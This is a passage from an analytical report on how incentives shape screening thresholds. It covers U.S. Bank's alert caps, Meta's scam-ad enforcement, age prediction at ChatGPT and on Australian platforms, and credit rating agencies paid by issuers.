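American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. A false alarm wastes an investigator's time, while a missed report has little consequence for the bank unless a regulator discovers it. U.S. Bank used software that scored its customers' activity every month. The bank investigated a fixed number of the highest-scoring accounts, as the software's vendor had originally recommended, rather than every account above a chosen score.

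The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) describes how the bank cut this number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. Like any limit on reviews, the cap set the working threshold, so the threshold rose as business expanded. The bank also capped alerts from six of its 22 "queries" (rules for spotting particular patterns), choosing the six that typically generated the most alerts.

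The bank based the caps on staff numbers. One employee noted that the number of query alerts under review was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". In 2012 the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and about 30 investigators. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) concludes that the bank kept the caps because they let it employ fewer people.

From 2007, the bank checked what the query caps were missing by having investigators review a sample of alerts just below the limit, a method called below-threshold testing. In November 2011, staff concluded that between 30% and 80% of the cases they had tested over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. FinCEN gives the average as 50%. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012. The complaint calls the bank's internal explanation for stopping a pretext. The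 bank's anti-money-laundering officer had warned in 2009 that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the tests should lead to more reviews.

The bank re-examined old transactions, mostly over six-month periods, after a 2015 order from its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). In 2014, a consultant had also sampled accounts below the limits.

| Check | Cases reviewed | Result |
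|---|---|---|
| Bank's below-threshold tests, reported in November 2011 | Alerts just below the query limits | 30–80% led to a report |
| Consultant's query sample | 68 accounts below the limits | 38% had activity with no reasonable explanation, or potentially so |
| Consultant's monthly-score sample | 97 accounts below the limit | 22% had activity with no reasonable explanation, or potentially so |
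| Bank's later re-run | 24,179 additional alerts | 2,121 late reports, or about 9% |

The share is highest just below the limit because those cases scored highest among the ones the bank skipped. The bank's 50% therefore does not mean that half of all the suppressed alerts were reportable. The re-run also covered activity other than the alerts suppressed by the caps. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late reports, on more than $318 million of transactions, to suppressed alerts. The other 593 came from high-risk customers, cash-handling services and unmonitored Western Union transfers.

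A review can be worth its cost even if it is unlikely to find anything reportable. The consultant estimated that a monthly limit of 1,000 instead of 500 would have produced 561 more reports between April 2006 and December 2008. If the limit was 500 throughout that period, that is one report for every 29 extra reviews, or about 3.4%. If a review costs $500 and a missed report is certain to bring a $25,000 penalty, the basic maximum for one violation, reviewing pays whenever the chance of finding something reportable is above 2%. Skipping a case with a 50% chance of being reportable makes financial sense only if the bank expects a missed report to cost it less than $1,000, which would be true if it put its chance of paying the penalty below one in 25.

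The bank reduced that chance by hiding the caps. In 2013, the chief compliance officer removed references to them from a presentation for the chief executive. The anti-money-laundering officer described the programme as using "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC. The regulator had asked for independent validation of the software since 2008, but the software's manager prepared the validations himself and had a colleague sign them. He told the colleague that outside auditors would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

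The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* lists a $528 million penalty against the bank's parent company and another $70 million payable to FinCEN. A separate Federal Reserve penalty brought the total to $613 million. That total covers more than the caps, because the case also involved inaccurate reports on cash transactions and the bank's failure to report a customer who ran an illegal payday lending scheme.

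### What the two cases can prove

The evidence against U.S. Bank is stronger because investigators reviewed cases that the caps had excluded, and the parent company admitted the facts in its agreement with prosecutors. FinCEN calls the violations willful, but it uses the word in a legal sense that includes recklessness and does not require an improper motive. The better evidence of motive is that staff, while using the caps, attributed them to a shortage of investigators.

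Meta's motive for the 95% bar is less clear. Reuters cites no document that explains the choice, and a company that mainly feared banning honest advertisers could have set the same bar. Revenue is a stated reason for the 0.15% limit and for the decision not to punish the Chinese partners. Those records show why particular employees made or defended these decisions, but not what Meta would have done if the advertisers had brought in no money. Staff may also write memos to win an argument, and whoever leaked these may have chosen the most damaging ones.

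Both cases became public because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often revenue and costs affect thresholds. People have little reason to leak documents from an operator whose threshold is sensible. But U.S. Bank was not unique. Its staff pointed out that the OCC had acted against other banks for the same problems, and FinCEN had already warned the industry that basing alert caps on staff numbers was reckless.

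Google also earns money from advertising, but an internal Meta review in April 2025 concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. Google says it has verified the identity of more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta's staff estimated that doing the same would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers would reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. Meta decided against it. Two companies with similar incentives can therefore make different choices, although nobody outside Google knows what threshold it uses to ban a suspected fraudster.

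Better evidence would come from comparing advertisers with the same score but different spending. Suppose that, among advertisers scored 0.96, Meta bans 95% of the small ones and 40% of the large ones. Revenue would be the obvious explanation, but large advertisers might also get a more careful human review that clears the honest ones. Independent investigators could test the second explanation by examining a sample of the large advertisers that Meta did not ban. If about 96% of them were fraudsters, careful review would not explain the gap.

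Researchers could also test whether Meta lowers the score at which it bans advertisers when a fine becomes more likely. Its conduct in Taiwan changed under the threat of large fines. Both tests require each advertiser's scores, spending and enforcement decisions. Meta has these records, and a court or regulator could order it to produce them.

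## Do age checks lean towards letting minors through?

Any age check will pass some minors, because 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds look and behave much alike. A large number of missed minors therefore does not by itself show that revenue influenced the threshold. The best-documented recent cases are ChatGPT, where OpenAI predicts users' ages from their behaviour, and the social networks that Australia's online safety regulator examined in early 2026.

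### From a face or a chat history to a decision

In facial age estimation, software estimates a person's age in years from a photograph or short video. The operator compares the estimate with a pass mark, and anyone whose estimate falls below it has to prove their age another way, usually with a document.

Age can be predicted from behaviour, without a camera. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals ChatGPT uses: how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. A model uses these signals to estimate whether the account likely belongs to someone under 18, and if so, ChatGPT adds protections.

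Raising the estimated age needed to pass a face check from 18 to 25 catches more minors, and so does lowering the probability at which a classifier flags a user as a minor.

Errors are most common near the legal age, where a small misjudgement is enough to misclassify someone. Suppose a face estimator is right on average and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. If it passes everyone it estimates to be 18 or over, it lets through 43% of people aged seventeen and a half, 20% of those aged fifteen and a half and 7% of those aged thirteen and a half. Estimating age from behaviour is no easier, because a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old in the same school year may ask for help with the same homework at the same hour.

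### What a buffer age costs adults

A buffer age sets the pass mark above the legal limit. Biometric Update reports that the industry typically recommends a buffer of two or three years. In the example above, a pass mark of 21 would cut the share of people aged 17.5 who get through from 43% to 12%, but it would also stop 80% of people aged 18.5.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age estimators from many companies on photographs of people whose ages it knows. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024; last updated August 2025) gives the share of people at each age whom an algorithm judges to be at least 25 or at least 28. The table shows the results for one of the strictest algorithms, from Idemia, and for the latest one NIST tested from Yoti, the company whose software Germany's regulator approved. The photographs come from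 US immigration offices.

| True age | Idemia passes at 25 | Idemia passes at 28 | Yoti passes at 25 | Yoti passes at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| 17 | 1.9% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| 18 | 3.0% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 3.3% | 24.2% | 7.3% |

For a legal limit of 18, the first three rows show missed minors and the last two show adults who pass. With Idemia's software and a pass mark of 25, a website would miss about one 17-year-old in fifty, but 97% of 18-year-olds and 90% of 20-year-olds would need other proof of age. Raising the mark to 28 would catch 12 more of every thousand 17-year-olds and require other proof from 69 more of every thousand 20-year-olds. It would also require it from many people aged 25 to 27, most of whom would have passed before.

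The choice of software matters as much as the buffer. An operator could announce a seven-year buffer, with a pass mark of 25, and still let through 52% of 17-year-olds if it used the weakest algorithm in the 2025 results.

The best algorithms now let fewer 17-year-olds through. In NIST's 2024 tests, the lowest share passing a check set at 25 was 4.7%, according to Biometric Update. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest share was 1.7% by May 2026, with a margin of error of one percentage point, for an algorithm from the German company Dermalog. Most of the gain came before August 2025, by which time Idemia had reached 1.9%. NIST (2026) calls these cases false positives, but this report calls them missed cases.

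Yoti reports that 0.6% of 13- to 17-year-olds pass when the pass mark is 21. NIST's results average 3.3% for ages 14 to 17, even at the stricter mark of 25. Both figures could be right, because NIST's average gives equal weight to six regions of birth and Yoti may have tested newer software on different people. But a regulator that relied on Yoti's figure could set too small a buffer.

The buffer also protects some groups less than others. In the NIST tests, Yoti's software judged 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 to be at least 25, but only 0.8% of boys. An operator could meet an overall cap on missed minors and still miss far more girls than if it set the pass mark for girls alone.

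### ChatGPT's age prediction

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for verified adults. Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* that the company responded to worries about children by saying ChatGPT would default to the under-18 experience if it could not confidently confirm a user's age.

As written, this policy leans against missing minors, which is the profitable error. How far it leans depends on what OpenAI means by "confidently". If OpenAI requires a 90% probability that the user is an adult, it adds protections when the probability that the user is a minor exceeds 0.10, which treats wrongly restricting an adult as one-ninth as bad as missing a minor. If 60% is enough, the threshold is 0.40 and wrongly restricting an adult counts as two-thirds as bad. OpenAI repeated the policy when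 it began rolling out age prediction on January 20, 2026, but did not give a threshold or an error rate in its announcement.

The protections reduce exposure to content such as graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, and sexual or violent role play. An adult whom ChatGPT wrongly classifies as a minor can remove the protections by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity verification company.

Some adults soon complained that they were stuck in teen mode, including paying subscribers described in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. The article suggests that a new account, late-night use or questions on topics that interest teenagers could cause this. Several subscribers objected more to having to prove their age than to the mistake itself, and one wrote that they would cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

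The system also missed minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that it classed about 12% of minors as adults "at times". With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million minors. The limits New York has set on this error for social media feeds average 5.6% across ages 13 to 17, if each age is equally common.

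OpenAI may have improved the system since the 12% measurement. Even if not, the figure does not show that the system leans towards letting minors through, because a classifier that separates teenagers from adults poorly will make many errors of both kinds at any moderate threshold. The complaints suggest that this one did. To tell whether OpenAI favoured one kind of error, an outsider would need the share of adults the system misclassified as minors and its error rates at other thresholds.

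### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

Adult mode would have increased the harm from each missed minor. If that harm rose from 40 units to 160 and a false alarm still counted as 10, the best threshold for the public would fall from 0.20 to about 0.06. A predictor and threshold good enough for filtering violent stories could therefore be far too lenient for allowing erotica, and the stricter threshold would have flagged many of the adults OpenAI hoped to attract as possible minors.

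OpenAI first planned the launch for December 2025 and then for early 2026. In January, its council of wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, warning of emotional dependency and of minors getting past the checks. OpenAI postponed the launch in early March, saying it wanted to focus on other products and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. Later that month, it shelved the feature indefinitely.

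People involved gave different reasons for shelving erotic ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. Staff questioned whether the feature fitted the company's mission, and engineers struggled to filter out illegal scenarios. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", although Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue.

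The age predictor's error rate, about 10% in internal tests, was another reason. This figure is less informative than the 12% because it seems to cover all users. If one user in ten were a minor, a system that treated everyone as an adult would also be wrong 10% of the time.

It is hard to say how much the predictor's age errors influenced the decision. OpenAI could have required an identity document for adult mode instead of relying on the predictor, and Altman had promised the feature only to verified adults. The company did give up possible revenue when missed minors were one of the known risks, but if the investors were right that the upside was small, this was also the profitable decision.

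### Where advertising enters

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which it now applies to eligible accounts it predicts belong to minors. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, adults on the Free and cheaper Go tiers may see ads, while teenagers currently see none on any tier.

A missed minor on Free or Go can therefore bring in advertising income that OpenAI wouldn't get if it had identified them correctly. When an adult is mistaken for a minor, OpenAI loses the same kind of income. In the earlier formula, the income from the missed minor adds to r and the income lost from the adult adds to C_FP, and both raise the threshold that would suit the company. This gives OpenAI an incentive to let more minors through, but doesn't show that it chose its threshold for that reason. None of the reports on ChatGPT's age predictor connects its threshold to advertising.

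The incentive to let minors through is partly a side effect of a rule that protects them. If OpenAI showed teenagers the same advertisements as adults, it would earn as much from a minor its age check caught as from one it missed, but teenagers would be worse off. Social networks that limit the advertising they show to minors face the same problem.

OpenAI also has reason to avoid mistaking minors for adults. In March it faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' deaths, including that of a 16-year-old in California, and it told investors the suits were among the top risks to its business. A small reduction in that risk could easily be worth more to the company than a few dollars of advertising revenue per teenager.

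### An appeal is another age check

OpenAI has to let adults it mistakes for minors leave ChatGPT for Teens, but minors can try the same process. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, anyone moved there by a new prediction gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government document or both.

Suppose the predictor misses 12 of every 100 minors and catches 88. If a quarter of those 88 try a selfie check and 20% of them pass, another four or five minors reach the adult version, and the overall miss rate rises to about 16%. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age after verification, so it would not re-check a 17-year-old who passes. This spares adults from repeated checks, but it makes the selfie check's accuracy nearly as important as the predictor's.

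### What Australia's regulator found

Australia's social networks had a similar problem when the ban on accounts for under-16s began in December 2025. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), the regulator's March report, describes at least one platform that contacted users who had already given an age under 16 and told them they could take an age check if that age was wrong. The platform said it wanted to avoid locking out people who had made a genuine mistake. The regulator thought it obvious that many children would take the check in the hope of passing.

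This invitation looks worse than an ordinary age check because of the base rate. Children often claim to be older to get an account, but few people of 16 or over claim to be 14 or 15. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 users who said they were 14 or 15 are really 16 or over, and the check passes 80% of them and 20% of the children. If all 1,000 take the check, the platform correctly restores 16 accounts and lets 196 children through. The platform could have corrected the genuine mistakes and passed far fewer children by asking these users for a document instead.

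eSafety notes that face estimates are less reliable near 16, and that platforms offering them to self-declared 14- and 15-year-olds "would have been aware" that many would pass wrongly. That is a strong criticism, but it concerns what the platforms could foresee and not why they did it.

Some platforms then allowed repeated attempts, in some cases ten or more, although recommended practice is no more than five. In the earlier bell-curve example, a child of fifteen and a half has a 20% chance of passing each try at a pass mark of 18, which is already two years above Australia's limit of 16. If the tries are independent, the child has a 67% chance of passing within five tries (1 − 0.8⁵) and an 89% chance within ten.

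To keep the child's overall chance of passing at 20% across five tries, the check could pass only about 4% of single attempts. In the same example, that would require a pass mark between 20 and 21, which is a buffer of nearly five years instead of two. One child's attempts are partly alike, so retries help less than this calculation suggests. But Hanaoka and colleagues excluded sessions in which a person can present their face again, so a good NIST result is not evidence that a check withstands retries.

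Other practices also favoured missed cases:

- Most platforms did not apply outside age checks at or near sign-up, so a child could open an account by typing in an older age.
- Some blocked a child who gave an age under 16 for only a few hours, after which the child could return with a different birth date.
- Some had models for inferring age from behaviour but chose not to use them for the ban, and others used models that took months to flag an account with high confidence.
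- Some let a user whom they later suspected of being under 16 repeat the same kind of check that the user had already passed.

By contrast, eSafety had received some complaints from people of 16 or over who had lost access, but it did not think this was a widespread problem on any platform. The errors it found were therefore mostly missed minors, which are the errors that profit platforms. This is better evidence of a lean than OpenAI's 12%, because it covers both kinds of error and several design choices that also favour letting minors through. Measured rates for both errors would be stronger evidence, since a regulator charged with keeping children off these platforms has more reason to look for missed minors than for wrongly blocked users.

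Some platforms doubted that their own models were effective, so they logged out every Australian user and required them to pass an outside age check before returning. Others introduced reasonable limits on retries after talking to the regulator. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, and more than 300,000 others by early March.

The effect on children was smaller than those totals suggest, partly because one child can have several accounts. In a study of more than 4,000 children and families, eSafety found that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% before the ban to 42.1% three months after it began. Participants mainly attributed the remaining accounts to weak age checks.

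Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney said in the same release that blamed "rational commercial behaviour" that the platforms had "engineered workarounds into their own age assurance systems", Biometric Update reports. The invitation to self-declared children fits that description best, since someone had to write and send it. However, the platform could have sent it out of its stated worry about wrongly blocked users. Internal records would show the reason, as they did for some of Meta's decisions on scam advertising.

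### Enforcement since March

The regulator, eSafety, may soon have such records. In March, it named Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* and said it was moving to an "enforcement stance". Proof that some children still have accounts will not be enough for it to win in court.

On June 29, the government announced it would double the maximum penalty from A$49.5 million to A$99 million, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). The plan would also let the regulator demand documents from platforms and from outsiders such as age-check providers, who know how many attempts a client allowed and which pass mark it chose. InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026) reports that by October the regulator was using its new powers, which include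 questioning current and former employees, and that the maximum penalty had reached A$109.2 million.

*Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on October 20 the communications minister, Anika Wells, said the regulator was preparing to take all five services to the Federal Court. The regulator had not yet filed a case. Responding to earlier criticism, Meta said it had removed access to more than 750,000 accounts it judged to belong to under-16s. It also said phone operating systems or app stores should supply a single reliable age signal. Such a signal would take part of the decision away from companies that profit from missed minors. But in March eSafety had found that some platforms were not using the age signals already available, including some that had for years called on app stores to do more.

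Two days after Wells's interview was published, *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children* (de Guzman, 2026) reported a separate class action against Meta.

### Complaints from one side only

Because misjudged adults complain and missed minors do not, a platform can drift towards missing minors even if nobody there thinks about revenue.

Suppose a network has 10,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to minors. Its age predictor restricts 900 of the minors and wrongly restricts 900 adults. Of those adults, 600 appeal, while parents report two of the 100 missed minors. The team responsible sees 600 false alarms and two misses, so it raises the threshold.

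| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adults wrongly restricted | 900 | 450 |
| Minors missed | 100 | 250 |
| Errors the team hears about | 602 | 305 |
| Harm, at 10 per false alarm and 40 per miss | 13,000 | 14,500 |

The team has halved the errors it can see but made the public worse off. If it judges its next change by the same evidence, it will probably raise the threshold again. The results would show a lean towards letting minors through, the profitable error, when compared with how the public weighs the two kinds of error, even though the team only wanted to stop annoying adults.

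Retraining can cause the same drift without any change to the written threshold. Each successful appeal gives engineers a confirmed example of an adult who behaves like a teenager, but they receive few confirmed examples of teenagers who behave like adults. A model trained on this lopsided set will underweight late-night homework questions as evidence of youth and give real minors lower scores.

OpenAI says it uses what it learns from deployment to refine its model, and TechRadar reports that user feedback will guide the improvements. This could lead to such a drift, but it does not show that one has happened. OpenAI could prevent it by testing each new version on accounts whose owners' ages it knows, including enough minors.

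Reports from parents are the closest thing to an appeal on behalf of the public, but parents often don't know what to report. The Australian study found that parents in some groups had become less aware of their children's social media use since the ban, particularly parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12.

Parents who did know often met obstacles. Some platforms demanded proof, such as a lawyer's letter, that the person reporting was the child's parent, even where they asked for less from someone vouching that a child was 16 or over. Others had a moderator review the reported account and left it open if nothing there suggested the owner's age.

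Platforms need some protection against malicious reports, but a report could trigger an age check, as it already did on some platforms. One-sided feedback can explain why a well-meaning team raises its threshold, but not why a platform would demand stronger proof to remove a child than to keep one.

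## Does it matter who pays the judge? Credit ratings and pollution audits

An outside auditor can correct an operator's bias only if the auditor does not share it. Companies that want an age-check certificate generally choose and pay the certifier. The international standard for these certificates dates only from 2025, so there is no long record of how strict the certifiers are. Credit rating agencies and pollution auditors have worked under similar arrangements for decades, and researchers have compared their judgements when different parties paid them.

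### Why a rating grade works like a threshold

A credit rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to default, or fail to pay its debts as promised. It publishes this estimate as a grade, from AAA for the safest bonds down to C or D. The estimated probability of default corresponds to a classifier's score, and each boundary between grades is a threshold.

For many borrowers, the most important rating boundary is between BBB and BB. Bonds rated BBB or above are investment grade, and the rest are speculative, or junk. *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) describes how American rules came to depend on ratings. In 1936 the US Treasury barred banks from investing in speculative bonds, and ratings later affected how much capital insurance companies had to hold. A company that falls just below the line loses potential buyers for its bonds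 and has to pay the remaining buyers more interest.

For a rating agency screening for risky borrowers, a missed case is a risky bond with a good grade, and a false alarm is a sound bond with a poor one. Missed cases cost investors money, while false alarms cost the bond's issuer, which is also the agency's customer under the issuer-pays arrangement. Missed cases are therefore the profitable error for the agency, although too many may destroy the reputation that makes its grades worth buying.

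Credit rating agencies used to earn their money by selling printed manuals of ratings to investors. Between 1968 and 1974, the large agencies began charging issuers instead. Behr and colleagues suggest that the photocopier may have caused this change, because investors could share a manual without paying for it.

### When Standard and Poor's began charging issuers

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. In the four years between, both agencies rated many of the same bonds, but only Moody's was paid by the issuers. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap to test whether such payment raises ratings, by comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

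A rise in S&P's ratings after it began charging bond issuers in 1974 would be weak evidence by itself that the fees were the cause, because the economy and the borrowers were changing too. Comparing S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds accounts for those changes. Suppose that, on a numerical scale, S&P's average rating went from 5.0 to 5.5 and Moody's from 5.2 to 5.5. Moody's average rose by 0.3 without any change in who paid, so the new fees could explain only the remaining 0.2 of S&P's 0.5 rise.

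Before the switch, S&P's grades were lower than Moody's on average, but afterwards the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a category. The higher grade reduced the interest an issuer had to offer by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved it $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

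S&P raised its grades only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had lower credit quality and so more to gain from a better grade. A general change in S&P's methods should have raised other grades as well. The earlier formula also predicts this concentration among high-fee bonds for a self-interested operator.

Issuers were already paying Moody's, however, so it was not a disinterested judge. The comparison shows that S&P's grades moved to match those of another issuer-paid agency once issuers were paying S&P too. S&P could have been too harsh before the switch rather than too lenient after it.

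In *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, Bonsall (2014) argues roughly that issuer-paid agencies' higher grades might reflect better information, because an agency with a contract can learn things from the issuer that investors don't know. Bonsall examined both agencies' switches to issuer pay and found that more optimistic issuer-paid ratings predicted higher future profits. Issuer-paid agencies also became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than agencies that investors paid. If companies had bought undeserved grades, the optimism should not have predicted higher profits.

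Both findings could be right. Better information gives an agency a better curve, but a fee can still move its threshold along that curve. The agency could then make fewer errors overall while more of them favoured its customers. Comparing bonds with the same grade, to see whether those from more valuable customers default more often, would help separate the two effects.

Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, made this kind of comparison in India, where some companies buy other services from the agencies that rate them. Agencies gave these customers higher grades than other agencies did. Among companies with the same grade, those that had bought other services defaulted more often. If the higher grades had come from better information, these companies would have defaulted less often, so this is stronger evidence that payment biases ratings than the 1974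 switch alone.

In June 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to base brokers' capital requirements on ratings, and accepted only those from agencies it recognised, initially S&P, Moody's and Fitch. Behr and colleagues found that companies Moody's rated after this change were more likely to default than companies it had given the same grade before. Moody's had charged issuers since 1970, so the switch to charging them cannot explain this decline in rating quality. The researchers attribute it to guaranteed business, since issuers now needed a rating from one of the three agencies whether or not it was accurate.

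They also conclude that Moody's ratings were affected more by the 1975 rule than by S&P's change of payment. This weakens the S&P comparison less than it seems to, because the rule applied to both agencies and their shared response should cancel out. If Moody's ratings became more generous after 1975, S&P had to loosen its own even further to keep up, and the 20% understates its total shift.

### Adjustments to the ratings of pooled debt

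A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools loans or bonds and divides the income into slices called tranches. The senior tranche is paid first, so it can be much safer than the loans behind it. A rating agency decides how much of the pool can carry a AAA grade. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) used data on 916 CDOs from one of the three large agencies, including the output of its risk model, to compare the grades it issued with those the model supported.

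The agency often made adjustments outside its model. In a 2009 draft of the paper, Griffin and Tang report that 84% of these adjustments increased the AAA share, and that the CDOs with the weakest results received the largest increases.

| CDOs grouped by model result | AAA share the model allowed | Adjustment | AAA share issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Average of all 916 | 63.4% | +12.1 points | 75.5% |
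| Highest fifth | about 85% | about 0 | 85.3% |

An adjustment is not improper in itself. The agencies said openly that a committee made the final decision and considered matters a model might leave out, such as the manager's experience or insurance against losses. But these factors explained very little of the difference. CDOs with large adjustments also suffered worse downgrades than the others, whereas they should have held up at least as well if analysts had spotted real strengths that the model ignored. By the draft's estimates, an adjustment ten points larger went with 21% to 38% higher odds of a more severe downgrade.

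The agency also applied a looser threshold than the one it published. Each agency sets a maximum probability of default for each grade, and Fitch's limit for a AAA tranche, for example, was 0.08% over seven years. At the agency in the study, only about 1% of AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met its published AAA limit, and more than nine in ten met only the limit for AA. From then on, most new tranches complied, but the agency kept applying the looser limit to the old ones. Griffin and Tang searched for an announcement of the change and found none.

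This second departure added only 2.7 points to the average AAA share, much less than the adjustments did. But if the agency had followed both its model and its published limits, the tranches it rated AAA would have been rated BBB on average. By July 2009, the agencies had downgraded almost two-thirds of the AAA ratings in the sample. The American housing collapse was a large part of the reason, so the downgrades do not measure the agencies' bias.

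Issuers paid for all these ratings, so the study cannot show what the agency would have done under another arrangement. The rating process gave issuers leverage. Sellers often needed a particular grade to issue a CDO at all, and the banks arranging the deals had the agencies' software and could predict the model's output. A bank that disliked an agency's terms could pay a small fee to leave and use another. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that agencies raised their grades when a competitor made more lenient assumptions, as we would expect if they feared losing the business.

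In 2008 the president of S&P told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence that the company had compromised its standards to please issuers. S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities and collateralized debt obligations, as *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts.

### Whether investors are better paymasters

Issuers may want grades that are too high, but investors don't always want accurate ones either. An investor who already owns a bond benefits when its grade rises, and one who has bet against it benefits when the grade falls. In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, Tang, Peytcheva and Li tested the effect of these interests with graduate business students acting as rating analysts. They gave each student a rating model's output for two companies, and told some that an important client owned the companies'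 securities and others that the client had bet against them.

The students gave higher ratings when the client stood to gain from them and lower ratings when it stood to lose. The bias was smaller when they believed that sophisticated investors followed the company. Professional analysts may behave differently, but they do receive the information that caused the bias. In January 2013, the SEC sanctioned the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones for falsely stating that it did not know its subscribers' positions. On at least three occasions, its founder and main analyst had learned whether a client would gain or lose.

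Neither investor-paid nor issuer-paid ratings are consistently better. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that issuers pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. An investor choosing among these agencies could therefore learn little from the payment model alone. The comparison is weaker evidence of how payment affects any one agency, because the agencies also differ in staff, methods and reputation. S&P's 1974 switch is better evidence of that effect because its competitor's payment model stayed the same.

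### When the law raised the cost of a missed case

After the financial crisis, Congress tried to change the agencies' incentives by making it easier to hold them liable for bad ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 did this, raising F, the expected penalty for a missed case. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that agencies then gave companies lower ratings and issued more false warnings. Reason's *Fed Regs Fail* (2015) reports from the study that non-investment-grade ratings became 20% more common, false warnings nearly doubled, and downgrades moved stock and bond prices about half as much as before.

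The formula predicts more false warnings, because a higher penalty for misses makes it worthwhile for an agency to issue warnings on weaker evidence. Dimitrov and colleagues find no evidence that the law made ratings more accurate, and they treat the weaker market response as a sign that downgrades had become less informative. But the lower bar for warnings can make each one less informative even if the agency is as skilled as before.

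Suppose that 50 of 1,000 companies will default. An agency warns about 100 of the 1,000, and 30 of those default, so 70 warnings are false. After the penalty rises, it warns about 170 companies, and 35 of those default, so 135 warnings are false. Investors would sensibly react less to each warning, because the share that prove correct has fallen from 30% to about 21%. The agency now catches five more defaults but gives 65 more false warnings, which is an improvement only if missing a default is more than 13 times as bad as giving a false warning.

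False warnings also cause harm. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after the law than similar companies without ratings. A good company near a grade boundary might put off building a factory because the new debt could lower its rating.

Dodd-Frank's effects varied between types of rating. S&P's ratings of US state governments became higher and more stable after the law, according to *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018). In *Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings*, Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2022) found that its effect on how informative ratings were depended on the complexity of the asset. The same increase in liability can therefore cause more false alarms in one kind of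 rating and barely affect another, which is a reason to measure both false alarms and missed cases after any change in penalties.

### The proposal to assign raters to issuers

Congress also considered taking away the issuer's choice of agency. In May 2010, the Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board overseen by the SEC. The board would have chosen which agency gave each new pooled-debt product its first rating. Issuers would still have paid for that rating, but they could no longer have chosen the most generous agency to provide it.

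The final Dodd-Frank Act ordered a study of the proposal instead of enacting it. The SEC delivered its report in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following May, but did not set up the assignment system. In 2025, *Credit Rating Inflation* still described a market in which clients pay for their own ratings.

Assigning agencies to issuers would have removed their incentive to please issuers, but would not necessarily have given them an incentive to be accurate. Lucas (2023) accepts in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that agencies inflate grades to win business, but thinks critics are wrong to expect accuracy once that incentive is gone. The decline in Moody's ratings after 1975 supports this concern, if guaranteed business was the cause. An assigned agency would also have guaranteed business, unless its future assignments depended on its record.

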